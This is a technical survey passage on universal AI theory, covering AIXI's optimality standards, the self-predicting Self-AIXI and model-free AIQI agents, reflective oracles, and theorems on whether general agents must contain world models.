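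### Learning to act well eventually

An agent with poor initial beliefs might still learn to act well in the long run. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for this. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment considered, the value of its behaviour approaches the best possible value. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, and it therefore fails even the weak standard.

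Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, if a computable rule determines how much later rewards count. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. To meet the standard, an agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But another environment could look exactly the same to this agent while a long enough run of "down" would unlock a reward of 1 on every later step, and the agent would never find out. A computable deterministic policy can't meet even the weak standard, because an environment can contain a copy of the policy and reward only the actions that the policy doesn't choose.

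If the weight of later rewards falls by a fixed percentage at each step, an incomputable policy can meet the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter's version goes through a list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the real one, but occasionally it follows a random sequence of actions instead. These sequences get longer and rarer. Random exploration helps because the agent tries actions that looked bad in advance. More simulation wouldn't help AIXI in the same way, because AIXI already considers every computable environment and needs observations that only the real environment can provide.

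Later researchers proved that the agent Inq, which chooses at random when to explore, meets the strong standard. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives another solution for more limited classes of environments, using agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis they still consider possible. These guarantees can be misleading because an agent that falls into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, since no other policy could do any better there. Leike and Hutter also warn that an agent may have to explore in ways it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous.

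### The case for Bayes-optimality

The main reason to keep AIXI's own standard, Bayes-optimality, is that the alternatives are either trivial, like Pareto optimality, or require so much exploration that they may be undesirable. Every agent has to start with some beliefs, and by definition no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's beliefs than AIXI's own. On this view, the dogmatic prior is a problem with the agent's beliefs, not with how it acts on them. An agent with good reason to expect endless punishment for disobedience would be right to obey. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may serve as a "gold standard", although they consider it a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

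AIXI sets a standard for which actions an agent should take, given its beliefs, but not for how the agent should choose those actions. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* makes a related point when it answers the complaint that AIXI can't improve its own code. It calls AIXI "a specification for optimal intelligence" and argues that an optimal intelligence has no need to improve itself. By this standard, searching possible futures is worthwhile when it leads to better actions, but an agent that acts equally well without searching is just as intelligent.

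## Can a universal agent do without search, or without a model?

A lookup table can score almost as well as AIXI, but only if someone has first worked out AIXI's actions and put them in the table. An agent that learned to act well from its own experience, without AIXI's search, would be stronger evidence against the search claim. Researchers have defined two such agents. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's model of the world but doesn't search over its own future actions. AIQI doesn't search either, and it also has no explicit model of the world.

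### Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour

AIXI plans from scratch after every percept, which wastes the work it did at the previous step. Programs such as MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, keep some of that work by distilling their search into a policy. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, a universal agent designed to rely on this kind of distillation as much as possible.

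Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is a mixture of environments, like AIXI's, and its weights change with each percept. The other is a mixture of policies, and its weights change with each action the agent takes. If one policy gave the agent's latest action a probability of 90 percent and another gave it 30 percent, the first policy's weight triples relative to the second's. The mixture of policies is a model of the agent itself, and using it is called self-prediction.

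The value of an action a after a history h is then:

Q(h, a) = Σ(π) ω(π) × Σ(ν) w(ν) × Q(ν, π, h, a)

Here ω(π) is the current weight of policy π, and w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν. The last term is the reward the agent would expect in ν if it took action a now and followed π from then on. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. AIXI's equation has a maximum at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI maximizes only at the present step and assumes that it will act as its self-model predicts at all later steps.

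The agent picks an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the average of those its self-model predicts. The action then becomes part of the history, the self-model learns from it, and the agent expects slightly better behaviour from itself in future. This raises its estimates for earlier actions that lead to situations where it now expects to act better, so one-step improvements can add up to long plans.

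Self-AIXI still simulates futures by running its model of itself against its model of the environment, as Kim and Lee (2026) describe it in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. It also compares the results for each possible next action, which is a search one step deep. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an agent must look for the best sequence of future actions, but not to the weaker claim that it must compare some futures. This approach is more practical because a program can estimate an average from a few random samples, whereas finding the best action at every later step usually takes much more computation.

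Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, removes even the last maximization. His agent predicts what the world would produce next if it were the world's turn and samples its own action from that prediction, much as a trainee cook does what the chef would have done. It keeps a predictive model that covers every computable pattern of interaction. Ortega argues that the expected number of large departures from what the world would have done is finite. But this guarantee covers only how closely the agent imitates, so the agent can still perform badly if the behavior it imitates is poor.

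### The agent that would not jump

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward, calculated under AIXI's beliefs, approaches AIXI's as the history gets longer. Self-AIXI therefore approaches the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. The first of the proof's two important assumptions is that Self-AIXI's policy is one of the policies in its mixture.

The second condition is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". An agent's shortfall is the amount by which its expected reward falls below AIXI's. The average shortfall after the actions that would make it largest must be less than 1/γ times the average after the actions the agent actually takes, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each reward relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, the limit is about 1.11 times. Roughly, the agent must be almost as well prepared for situations it avoids as for those it gets into. Catt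 and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objected to both assumptions. Catt and colleagues had given no example of a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI, and he wrote that the second assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". He illustrated this with an example suggested by a researcher known as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

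Suppose that staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim, expects 1, and jumps. Self-AIXI might start with a self-model that gives only a 40 percent chance that it would swim, so it expects 0.4 from jumping and stays on the beach. It would certainly swim once in the water, because swimming is the better choice there, but it never jumps, so it never learns this. Assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy means assuming that it already knows it would swim.

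Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, accepted the convergence theorem, but they too noted that Self-AIXI must explore enough to learn how the world works. They proposed an internal reward for reaching situations in which the agent's actions have many distinguishable outcomes. Wyeth tried to replace the disputed assumption with a more transparent one, that the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour are already close to the truth, but he later marked his theorem as broken.

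Kim and Lee repaired the proof by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability τ at each step. If the islands were a video game in which a drowned character returns to the beach, the agent would sooner or later jump by accident, swim, and learn that it is the kind of agent that swims. With two actions and τ = 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 5 percent at every step, so the agent eventually tries every short sequence of actions and its predictions about them must become accurate. The repair removes the second assumption but not the first. It also weakens the result, because an agent that never stops acting randomly can only come within some margin of the best policy.

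An agent that doubts it will carry out its own plans is sometimes right. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster, in a building where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions but doesn't predict them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn to stay out. AIXI's search relies on the assumption that it will carry out its plans, which an agent with a model of itself can check against experience.

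Catt and colleagues also tested the idea in five small games, using programs that approximate the two agents. Both programs predicted percepts with context tree weighting, a method that averages many simple models that predict the next bit from recent ones. Both chose actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. To continue each sampled future beyond the part already explored, the AIXI program used random actions, while the Self-AIXI program used the actions its self-model predicted.

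| Game | AIXI program | Self-AIXI program |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

These are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Catt and colleagues saw an advantage for self-prediction in the first three games and no significant difference in the other two. They ran each program only once per game, so the smaller differences mean little. More importantly, the Self-AIXI program still ran 500 simulations for every decision, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can do without search. It does suggest that a self-model makes search more efficient.

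### AIQI predicts only its own reward

Until recently, every agent with a proof of optimality in such general environments used an explicit model of its environment. Kim and Lee set out to find one that didn't. Their agent, whose full name is Universal AI with Q-Induction, learns to predict how much reward will follow each action and makes no other predictions. It works as follows:

1. It computes the return for past steps. The return for a step is the sum of the next H rewards, each weighted γ times as much as the one before, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep the result between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, H is 3 and the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, the return is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625.
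2. It rounds each return down to a multiple of 1/M. If M is 10, 0.625 becomes 0.6.
3. It inserts past returns into its history at every Nth step. The return for step 6 depends on the rewards at steps 6, 7 and 8, so the agent can't insert it straight away. If N is 4, the history that the agent uses at step 10 contains the returns for steps 2 and 6.
4. It gives this history and each possible action to a mixture of return-predictors. A return-predictor assigns a probability to every possible return, and it gains weight when it gave a high probability to the returns that occurred.
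5. It averages the predicted returns for each action. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it picks an action at random.

At step 11, AIQI uses a second mixture and a second copy of the history, this one with returns at steps 3 and 7. With N = 4, it has four mixtures and four copies of the history, which it uses in rotation. The agent never has to predict an observation or consider its later actions. AIQI resembles the driver who attaches a value to each route by habit, except that its values can depend on everything that has happened so far.

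Kim and Lee proved that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This means that for any positive margin ε, there are settings with which the value of AIQI's behaviour eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, with probability one. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the theorem requires a horizon of at least 66 steps, returns rounded to increments of 0.001 or finer, a random action at most once in a thousand steps, and 104 mixtures used in rotation.

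AIXI can't match this guarantee because it is deterministic, and Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can meet it when the margin is below 1/4. AIQI's advantage comes from its random actions, not from its lack of a model. Kim and Lee also showed that AIQI eventually comes within ε of being Bayes-optimal, which is the standard AIXI is designed to meet.

### Why one-step improvements are enough

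AIQI ends up with good long-term behaviour even though it improves only its next action. The first step of the proof is that the mixture's predictions approach those of the correct return-predictor, if that predictor is in the mixture. Random actions extend this to situations that the agent would otherwise avoid. The next step is that, because AIQI picks the action with the highest predicted return, it eventually can't gain more than a small amount, δ, by changing one action and then behaving as usual.

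The third part shows that if no single change helps much, no combination of changes does either. If a better policy differs from AIQI's at several steps, the two policies agree after the last of those steps, so changing only that last action would already help. Once AIQI has corrected it, the same reasoning applies to the step before. In the island game, the agent first learns to swim when it is in the water, and this makes jumping the best action on the beach.

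In Kim and Lee's proof, the gap to the best policy at one step is at most γ times the average gap at the next step, plus δ. Applying this L times gives:

gap ≤ γ^L + δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.005 and L = 38, the gap is at most about 0.018 + 0.05 = 0.068. The first term covers everything after L steps, which has little weight because of discounting. Learning thus does gradually, over many visits to similar situations, what AIXI's nested maxima do within a single decision.

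### AIQI against a planning program

Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI using context tree weighting and compared it with the AIXI program in three games, running each game eight times. One was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The others were Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and a 4×4 grid where the agent has to find its way to a goal.

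The AIQI program earned more reward for the same computing time in all three games. It decided much faster because it ran no simulations, while the AIXI program ran 200 per decision, or 40 in the grid. Kim and Lee note that the AIXI program can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

This counts against planning only when time is the main constraint. The AIQI program ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI program for 10,000, so AIQI had ten times as much experience to learn from. Planning might be better for an agent that can take only a limited number of steps. Kim and Lee also set N equal to H, but their theorem requires a larger N, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the AIQI program.

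### The grain-of-truth problem

AIQI's proof assumes that the correct return-predictor is in the mixture. This is a grain-of-truth assumption, a term from 1993 work by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. For AIXI, the assumption means only that the true environment is among those considered, because AIXI chooses its actions by planning and never has to predict them.

The assumption is circular for AIQI. The return after an action depends on what AIQI does next, which depends on its mixture. But the mixture has to contain the correct prediction of that return. If the correct predictor is missing, adding it may change AIQI's behaviour and so make a different predictor correct. Self-AIXI has the same problem with its mixture of policies.

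The known solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015. It answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program could use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0 and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. In such cases the oracle can answer at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so neither output is more likely and there is no contradiction. Kim and Lee therefore let AIQI break ties at random. If the environment can also be described using the oracle, the class of all return-predictors that can use the oracle contains the correct one. This solution shows that the assumptions are consistent but not how to build the agent, because no ordinary computer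 can run a reflective oracle.

Agents that predict each other face the same circularity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles to ensure a grain of truth, for agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about others like it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Ortega instead updates his agent's beliefs only on what the world does, because treating its own actions as evidence could make the agent more confident without new information about the world.

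AIQI's guarantee also sets no limit on how long learning takes. With the settings above and two actions, Kim and Lee's proof applies only after the error in the predicted probabilities has fallen below about 10^−129. The agent may need far less accuracy than this, but the proof doesn't show that a larger error would be acceptable. The agent also may not survive that long. If drowning were permanent and the agent kept crossing, one of its random actions would eventually drown it, and it would then count as optimal, as any agent in an inescapable trap does.

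### Learning from someone else's behaviour

Suppose an agent must learn to act well by watching a history produced by another policy. Its policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in each of them, its value approaches the best possible value as the history grows. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a given class and source of behaviour, AIXI is too. Neither of the other agents fully shares this advantage.

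Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can't always learn the best action by watching someone else act. In a version of their counterexample, a safe opens after three right turns in a row and gives a reward of 1. Starting right and then making a mistake earns nothing, and starting left earns 0.3. The person AIQI watches completes only 15 percent of the attempts that begin with a right turn, so the average reward is 0.15 for starting right and 0.3 for starting left. AIQI learns these averages correctly and turns left, although three right turns would earn 1 every time.

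AIXI turns right three times. In the proof, the class contains only this one environment, so AIXI knows the rule from the start. But an AIXI with a broader class could learn the rule from the record, since some of the attempts succeed. It can use what happened after each sequence of turns without assuming that it will be as clumsy as the person it watched.

Self-AIXI might fail here even with a perfect model of the safe. If its self-model learned from the same record, it would expect to complete only 15 percent of its attempts and would turn left. Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing also assumes that its predicted behaviour is already almost as good as that of a policy that learns to act optimally. They had not yet found interesting classes of environments and policies that meet all the conditions. To avoid the mistake, the agent needs more than a model. It must also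 consider behaviour it has never seen, which AIXI does by searching over its future actions.

A finite record does no lasting harm to AIQI, because AIQI's guarantee applies again once it acts for itself and learns from its own returns. The problem arises when AIQI can only observe and cannot act.

| | AIXI | Self-AIXI | AIQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Percepts | Percepts and its own actions | Its own returns |
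| Explicit world model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search over later actions | Yes | No | No |
| What its hypotheses must include | The environment | The environment and its own policy | The returns its own policy brings |
| Main guarantee | Bayes-optimal from the first step | Approaches AIXI under a disputed assumption, or comes within ε of the best policy if it explores | Eventually comes within ε of the best policy |
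| Learns from another policy's behaviour | Whenever any policy can | Proved only under an extra assumption | Not always |

### Is AIQI really model-free?

A defender of the model claim can reply that a return-predictor may be a program that simulates the world. Such a program would contain the rules of the environment and a copy of the agent's policy, run them together for H steps many times, and output how often each return occurred. AIQI's definition allows this program, and in a complicated world it might be the simplest one that predicts the returns correctly. AIQI would then rely on a simulator every time it acted.

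The same is true of Self-AIXI's self-model. Catt and colleagues point out that a mixture of all computable policies can evaluate and improve policies internally. A policy in the mixture could therefore search possible futures, even though the formula that defines Self-AIXI doesn't.

So "model-free" describes how Kim and Lee define AIQI and doesn't specify what happens inside its predictors. But the reply shows only that the predictors could contain a simulator. Suppose an agent sees a busy street through a camera and earns a reward for pressing a button whenever a lamp in the corner of the picture is lit. AIXI's model has to predict the traffic because the traffic is part of what the agent observes, but a correct return-predictor can ignore the traffic and use only the lamp.

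The program that Kim and Lee tested is easier to inspect than the ideal agent. It stores statistics about which returns followed which recent bits, and updates them only on the bits that represent returns. It never learns to predict observations, and it did well in three games without simulating anything. The games are small enough for these statistics to suffice, so the results don't show what a predictor would have to contain in a richer world.

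One could still call a return-predictor a very limited model, since its forecasts depend on the environment. It need not distinguish between two actions that lead to completely different scenes but bring the same return. Kim and Lee accordingly claim only that an agent can be asymptotically optimal without an *explicit* world model. AIQI also has a single, fixed reward to predict, whereas the theorem that general agents contain world models is about agents that can pursue many different goals.

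## Must a general agent contain a model of its world?

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that worked in ordinary offices without supervision. Each robot had several parts running in parallel, each of which produced one kind of activity by linking perception directly to action. Brooks held that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a corridor whenever it needs to has little use for a stored description of it.

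*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later passage in which Brooks rejected the criticism that he had advocated no representation at all. He objected to traditional artificial intelligence's representation schemes and to explicit representations of goals, but accepted "partial models of the world". His robots also did only what he had built them to do, so their success doesn't show what an agent would need if people could give it almost any goal.

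### The good regulator theorem

Two decades earlier, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove a result that seems to contradict Brooks. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. The state of the system and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. The best regulators make this entropy as low as possible.

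Full heating on a cold day and half heating on a mild day might both bring a house to 20 degrees, while half heating on a cold day brings it only to 15. A regulator that sometimes uses half heating on cold days would keep the temperature steadier if it always used full heating on those days. In general, if a regulator takes actions with different outcomes in the same state, it can lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting towards the action whose outcome is more common overall. The best regulators therefore only vary their actions in a given state when the outcome is the same. This variation serves no purpose, so the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state, which makes its actions a function of the system's states. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

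This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that a rule that copies the system's state would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees this state directly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could do just as well without being models, though they would be more complex than necessary. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition covers even systems that don't use an internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need one.

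Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator must keep a model. It has to make optimal decisions and store some information until it decides. Storage must be limited enough that it keeps as little information as possible. Finally, information that arrives later must be able to change which of many different problems it has to solve.

Suppose a night nurse examines a patient and leaves a note for a doctor, who will face one of many possible decisions in the morning. If two sets of symptoms both mean a 70 percent chance of infection, the nurse can write the same note for both. If one means 70 percent and the other 60, and the doctor may have to decide about a drug worth giving only above 65 percent, the notes must differ. With enough possible decisions, the shortest adequate note amounts to a statement of the probabilities. That note describes only the patient's present condition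 and need not predict what a treatment would do, so it is not a world model.

Another repair makes the model depend on an observer as well as the regulator. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input. These beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, but it has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. The paper explains apparently model-free robots in this way. The theorem covers every good regulator, but it doesn't distinguish agents that predict a great deal from agents that predict nothing.

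### Goals on request

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set a stricter standard. They gave a procedure for extracting numerical predictions from an agent's policy, which anyone can check against the environment. They proved that the procedure works for every agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, regardless of its training or internal workings.

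The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible outcomes such as drowning.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault, so it has to judge which is more likely to work.

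The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal of depth n or less it must satisfy:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The number δ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60 percent of the time. The theorem states that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

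√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

### Reading a probability from a series of bets

The estimate comes from the agent's choices between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose that pressing a worn lift button brings the lift with probability 0.3. A researcher tells a robot to press the button on ten separate visits. The robot succeeds if it first raises its left arm and the lift then comes at most k times, or if it first raises its right arm and the lift then comes more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the lift comes, so its only decision is which arm to raise, and that choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

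| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

An optimal robot raises its right arm for k = 0, 1 and 2 and its left arm from k = 3 onwards. The median number of successes is therefore three out of ten visits, which gives an estimated probability of 0.3. This estimate is approximate because any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same switch. More visits would narrow the range. In the theorem's terms, this goal has a depth of 21, counting the first action and two subgoals for each visit. The robot must first get to the button and press it, then see the required result.

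The robot can't do well on these goals if its information is false. If it believed that the lift came 60 percent of the time, it would switch bets at k = 6. At k = 5 it would then bet on more than five successes, which would succeed about 5 percent of the time, while the other bet would succeed 95 percent of the time.

A robot with δ = 0.5 has more freedom, since it may choose the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It may therefore choose either bet at k = 2 and k = 3. At k = 1 it must bet on more than one success, and at k = 4 it must bet on at most four. So the switch comes at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4.

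Asking such questions about every state, action and result recovers all the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues describe this as the missing one of three inferences. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model, and their procedure derives the model from the policy and the goals.

### How accurate must the model be?

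For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible error is:

| Failure rate δ | Depth n = 50 | Depth n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

For any δ below 1, increasing n can make the error as small as you like. So even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy must have accurate information if it maintains that performance on goals with hundreds of subgoals.

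The theorem requires less detail about rare events. Fifty subgoals are enough for 24 visits to the lift. If the lift came less than about 2.8 percent of the time, it would more likely than not fail to come on any of those visits, so an optimal robot would bet exactly as it would if the lift never came. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals can have a sparse model that leaves out unlikely transitions, and that it needs more detail only as its goals get longer or its success rate rises.

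They also tested the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in a given state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The test used simpler bets, such as one success against several failures in a row. In the lift example, a robot should bet on three failures in a row (a chance of 0.343) over one success (0.3), and on one success over four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices alone place the probability of success between about 0.28 and 0.32.

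For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with goals up to depth 10 to 0.155 with goals up to depth 600. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031. Deeper goals helped only up to a point because the researchers can't recover more than the agent has learned, and in 500 steps an agent tries each action in each state only five times on average. Richens and colleagues also measured how deep the goals could get before an agent's average failure rate exceeded 0.04. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as in the theorem.

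Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked, which suggests that it may need only good average performance. But these agents already planned with an explicit model. Because the procedure used only their choices, the experiment shows that it can recover a model from behaviour, but doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit model would have learned the same information.

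### Different abilities require different knowledge

An agent that cares only about the next step does not need to know any transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved this for agents that are optimal at every goal they could achieve immediately after one action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If two buttons call the lift equally often, pressing the first is optimal whether they work 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, so an observer cannot infer that number from the robot's choice. The ten-visit goals do let an observer infer it, because the robot has to compare the possible results of one action instead of comparing two actions.

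An agent that must cope with changes in its environment needs more than transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues cite a 2024 result by two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of these changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose a switch always turns on a lamp and a bell at the same moment. To plan with the switch, a robot only has to know that both will come on. To predict what the switch will do after someone disconnects the bell, the robot also has to know whether the bell triggers the lamp or the lamp triggers the bell. Achieving new goals in a familiar environment therefore requires strictly less knowledge than adapting to a changed one.

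Richens and colleagues suggest that danger could have made models necessary in nature. An animal that can safely try again may learn each task by trial and error. An animal that could die from its first mistake has to succeed without practice, and if it can do this for enough goals, the theorem applies. This could explain why models evolved, but the theorem doesn't show that any real animal faced such a range of goals.

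### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the complete state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents. For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise succeeds half the time, since one of the two bets always wins. That is at least half the best policy's success rate, so with δ = 0.5 the robot could toss a coin for every question, and its choices would reveal nothing.

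When δ is below one half, the robot must favour the better bet whenever the two differ enough, and the researcher can look for the point where its preference changes. The estimate is less precise, with an error of at most 0.28 under Cifuentes's bound for 25 visits, a true probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.4, compared with 0.13 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes thinks the loss of precision is reasonable, because random choices often let an agent or a computer program solve a problem with less understanding of it.

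The extension to hidden states is more surprising. Suppose the robot's camera is broken and every place looks the same to it. If it wanders and presses buttons at random, it will still eventually reach the lift and press the right button ten times, since there is no deadline. Again, only its first action requires any knowledge. To choose the better bet, it must know how often the lift comes, even though it will never find out whether it won.

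Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state of the world. If all places look the same and the goals refer only to what the robot sees, an optimal robot may need no knowledge of the lift. He also warns that the result could fail if goals lost value over time, because wandering at random would no longer be the best way to reach the button. This restriction is important because a useful robot should take account of how long it takes.

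Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals that the agent has to master. The original theorem relies on goals that cover many possible sequences of results, such as 1,024 for a goal about ten visits. He proved that bets between just two sequences, such as one success or four failures in a row, are enough for deterministic agents with δ below one half. As the depth n grows, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than one over the square root of n. This makes it harder to dismiss the theorem by arguing that no real agent could master so many complicated goals.

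### A model in the policy

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, meaning that an agent can't become general without learning how its world works. Their theorem doesn't rule out model-free training, since an agent trained that way could learn this implicitly. It is also consistent with Brooks's acceptance of partial models, but it counts against the hope that an agent could be ready for many long tasks without the difficulty of learning a model.

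The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent uses what it has learned. Richens and colleagues say themselves that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table with an action for every goal and every history would meet their conditions. A researcher could query the table about the ten visits, find the switch at k = 3 and conclude that the lift comes about 30 percent of the time. Each query would only retrieve an entry, without simulating a visit to the lift.

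A record of which way a balance tips for enough combinations of parcels determines their relative weights, even if it lists no weights. The table determines the transition probabilities in the same way, but someone else has to work them out. A system can therefore pass the test without using an internal model, so Thobani's objection to the earlier theorems still has some force. But the new test is much stricter. A regulator that always does the same thing fails it, and so does an agent that only has to be good at immediate goals.

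The information might also be of little use to the agent itself. The proof needs only a small set of goals, so a table could contain correct answers to all the questions about the lift and every other transition but have no entries for any other goal. Richens and colleagues say that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to work out good policies for new goals, but the agent would need some way to extract the information from its policy and calculate with it. Conversely, an agent with an excellent model may be so bad at planning that it fails most goals, and the procedure could then fail to detect the model. Researchers can sometimes find such knowledge by looking inside a trained network, whereas the procedure uses only the agent's choices.

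The theorem supports the model claim, but only for agents that can achieve many multi-step goals. It does not support the search claim.

### Why AIQI is not a counterexample

AIQI gets close to optimal behaviour by predicting only its own future reward. This does not contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which is about agents that can pursue any of a huge number of goals as soon as someone requests it. AIQI has only a single stream of reward to maximise, and its guarantee allows it to make mistakes for as long as it needs to learn.

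Suppose AIQI earns a reward only when it reaches the top floor, and can take either the lift or the stairs. It learns how much reward to expect after pressing the button. This number reflects both how often the lift comes and how long the ride takes, so a fast lift that rarely comes could have the same value as a slow one that comes often. AIQI can choose correctly between the lift and the stairs without distinguishing these cases, and nobody could recover the probability of 0.3 from its choice.

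The situation changes if AIQI has to pursue many goals. Its observations could include a new goal from time to time, with a reward of 1 for achieving it. These goals would all belong to one environment, so AIQI's guarantee would cover its average success at them. One goal might be for the lift to arrive at the next step. Ignoring rewards from later goals, the expected reward for pressing the button is then 0.3, which is the transition probability. With a similar goal for every state, AIQI's reward predictions would include a prediction of what each action leads to, although its designers gave it no explicit model.

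This would happen only for goals that came up often enough and mattered enough. AIQI could neglect a goal that takes hundreds of steps, because failing at it would barely count under AIQI's discounted standard. Under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, such a goal counts fully however long it takes, and long goals require the most accurate models.

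## How do working programs plan with a model?

No computer can calculate AIXI's mixture of all programs or search all of its possible futures, so a working program has to approximate both. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that does this and ran on an ordinary workstation. The agent predicts with context tree weighting and chooses its actions with Monte Carlo tree search.

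### A smaller set of hypotheses

The agent writes its history as a string of bits. It considers every prediction suffix tree up to a certain depth, rather than every possible program. Such a tree uses the last few bits to give a probability that the next bit is 1. The number of bits it uses can depend on their values. For example, one tree might use only the last bit if that bit was 1, but the last two bits if it was 0.

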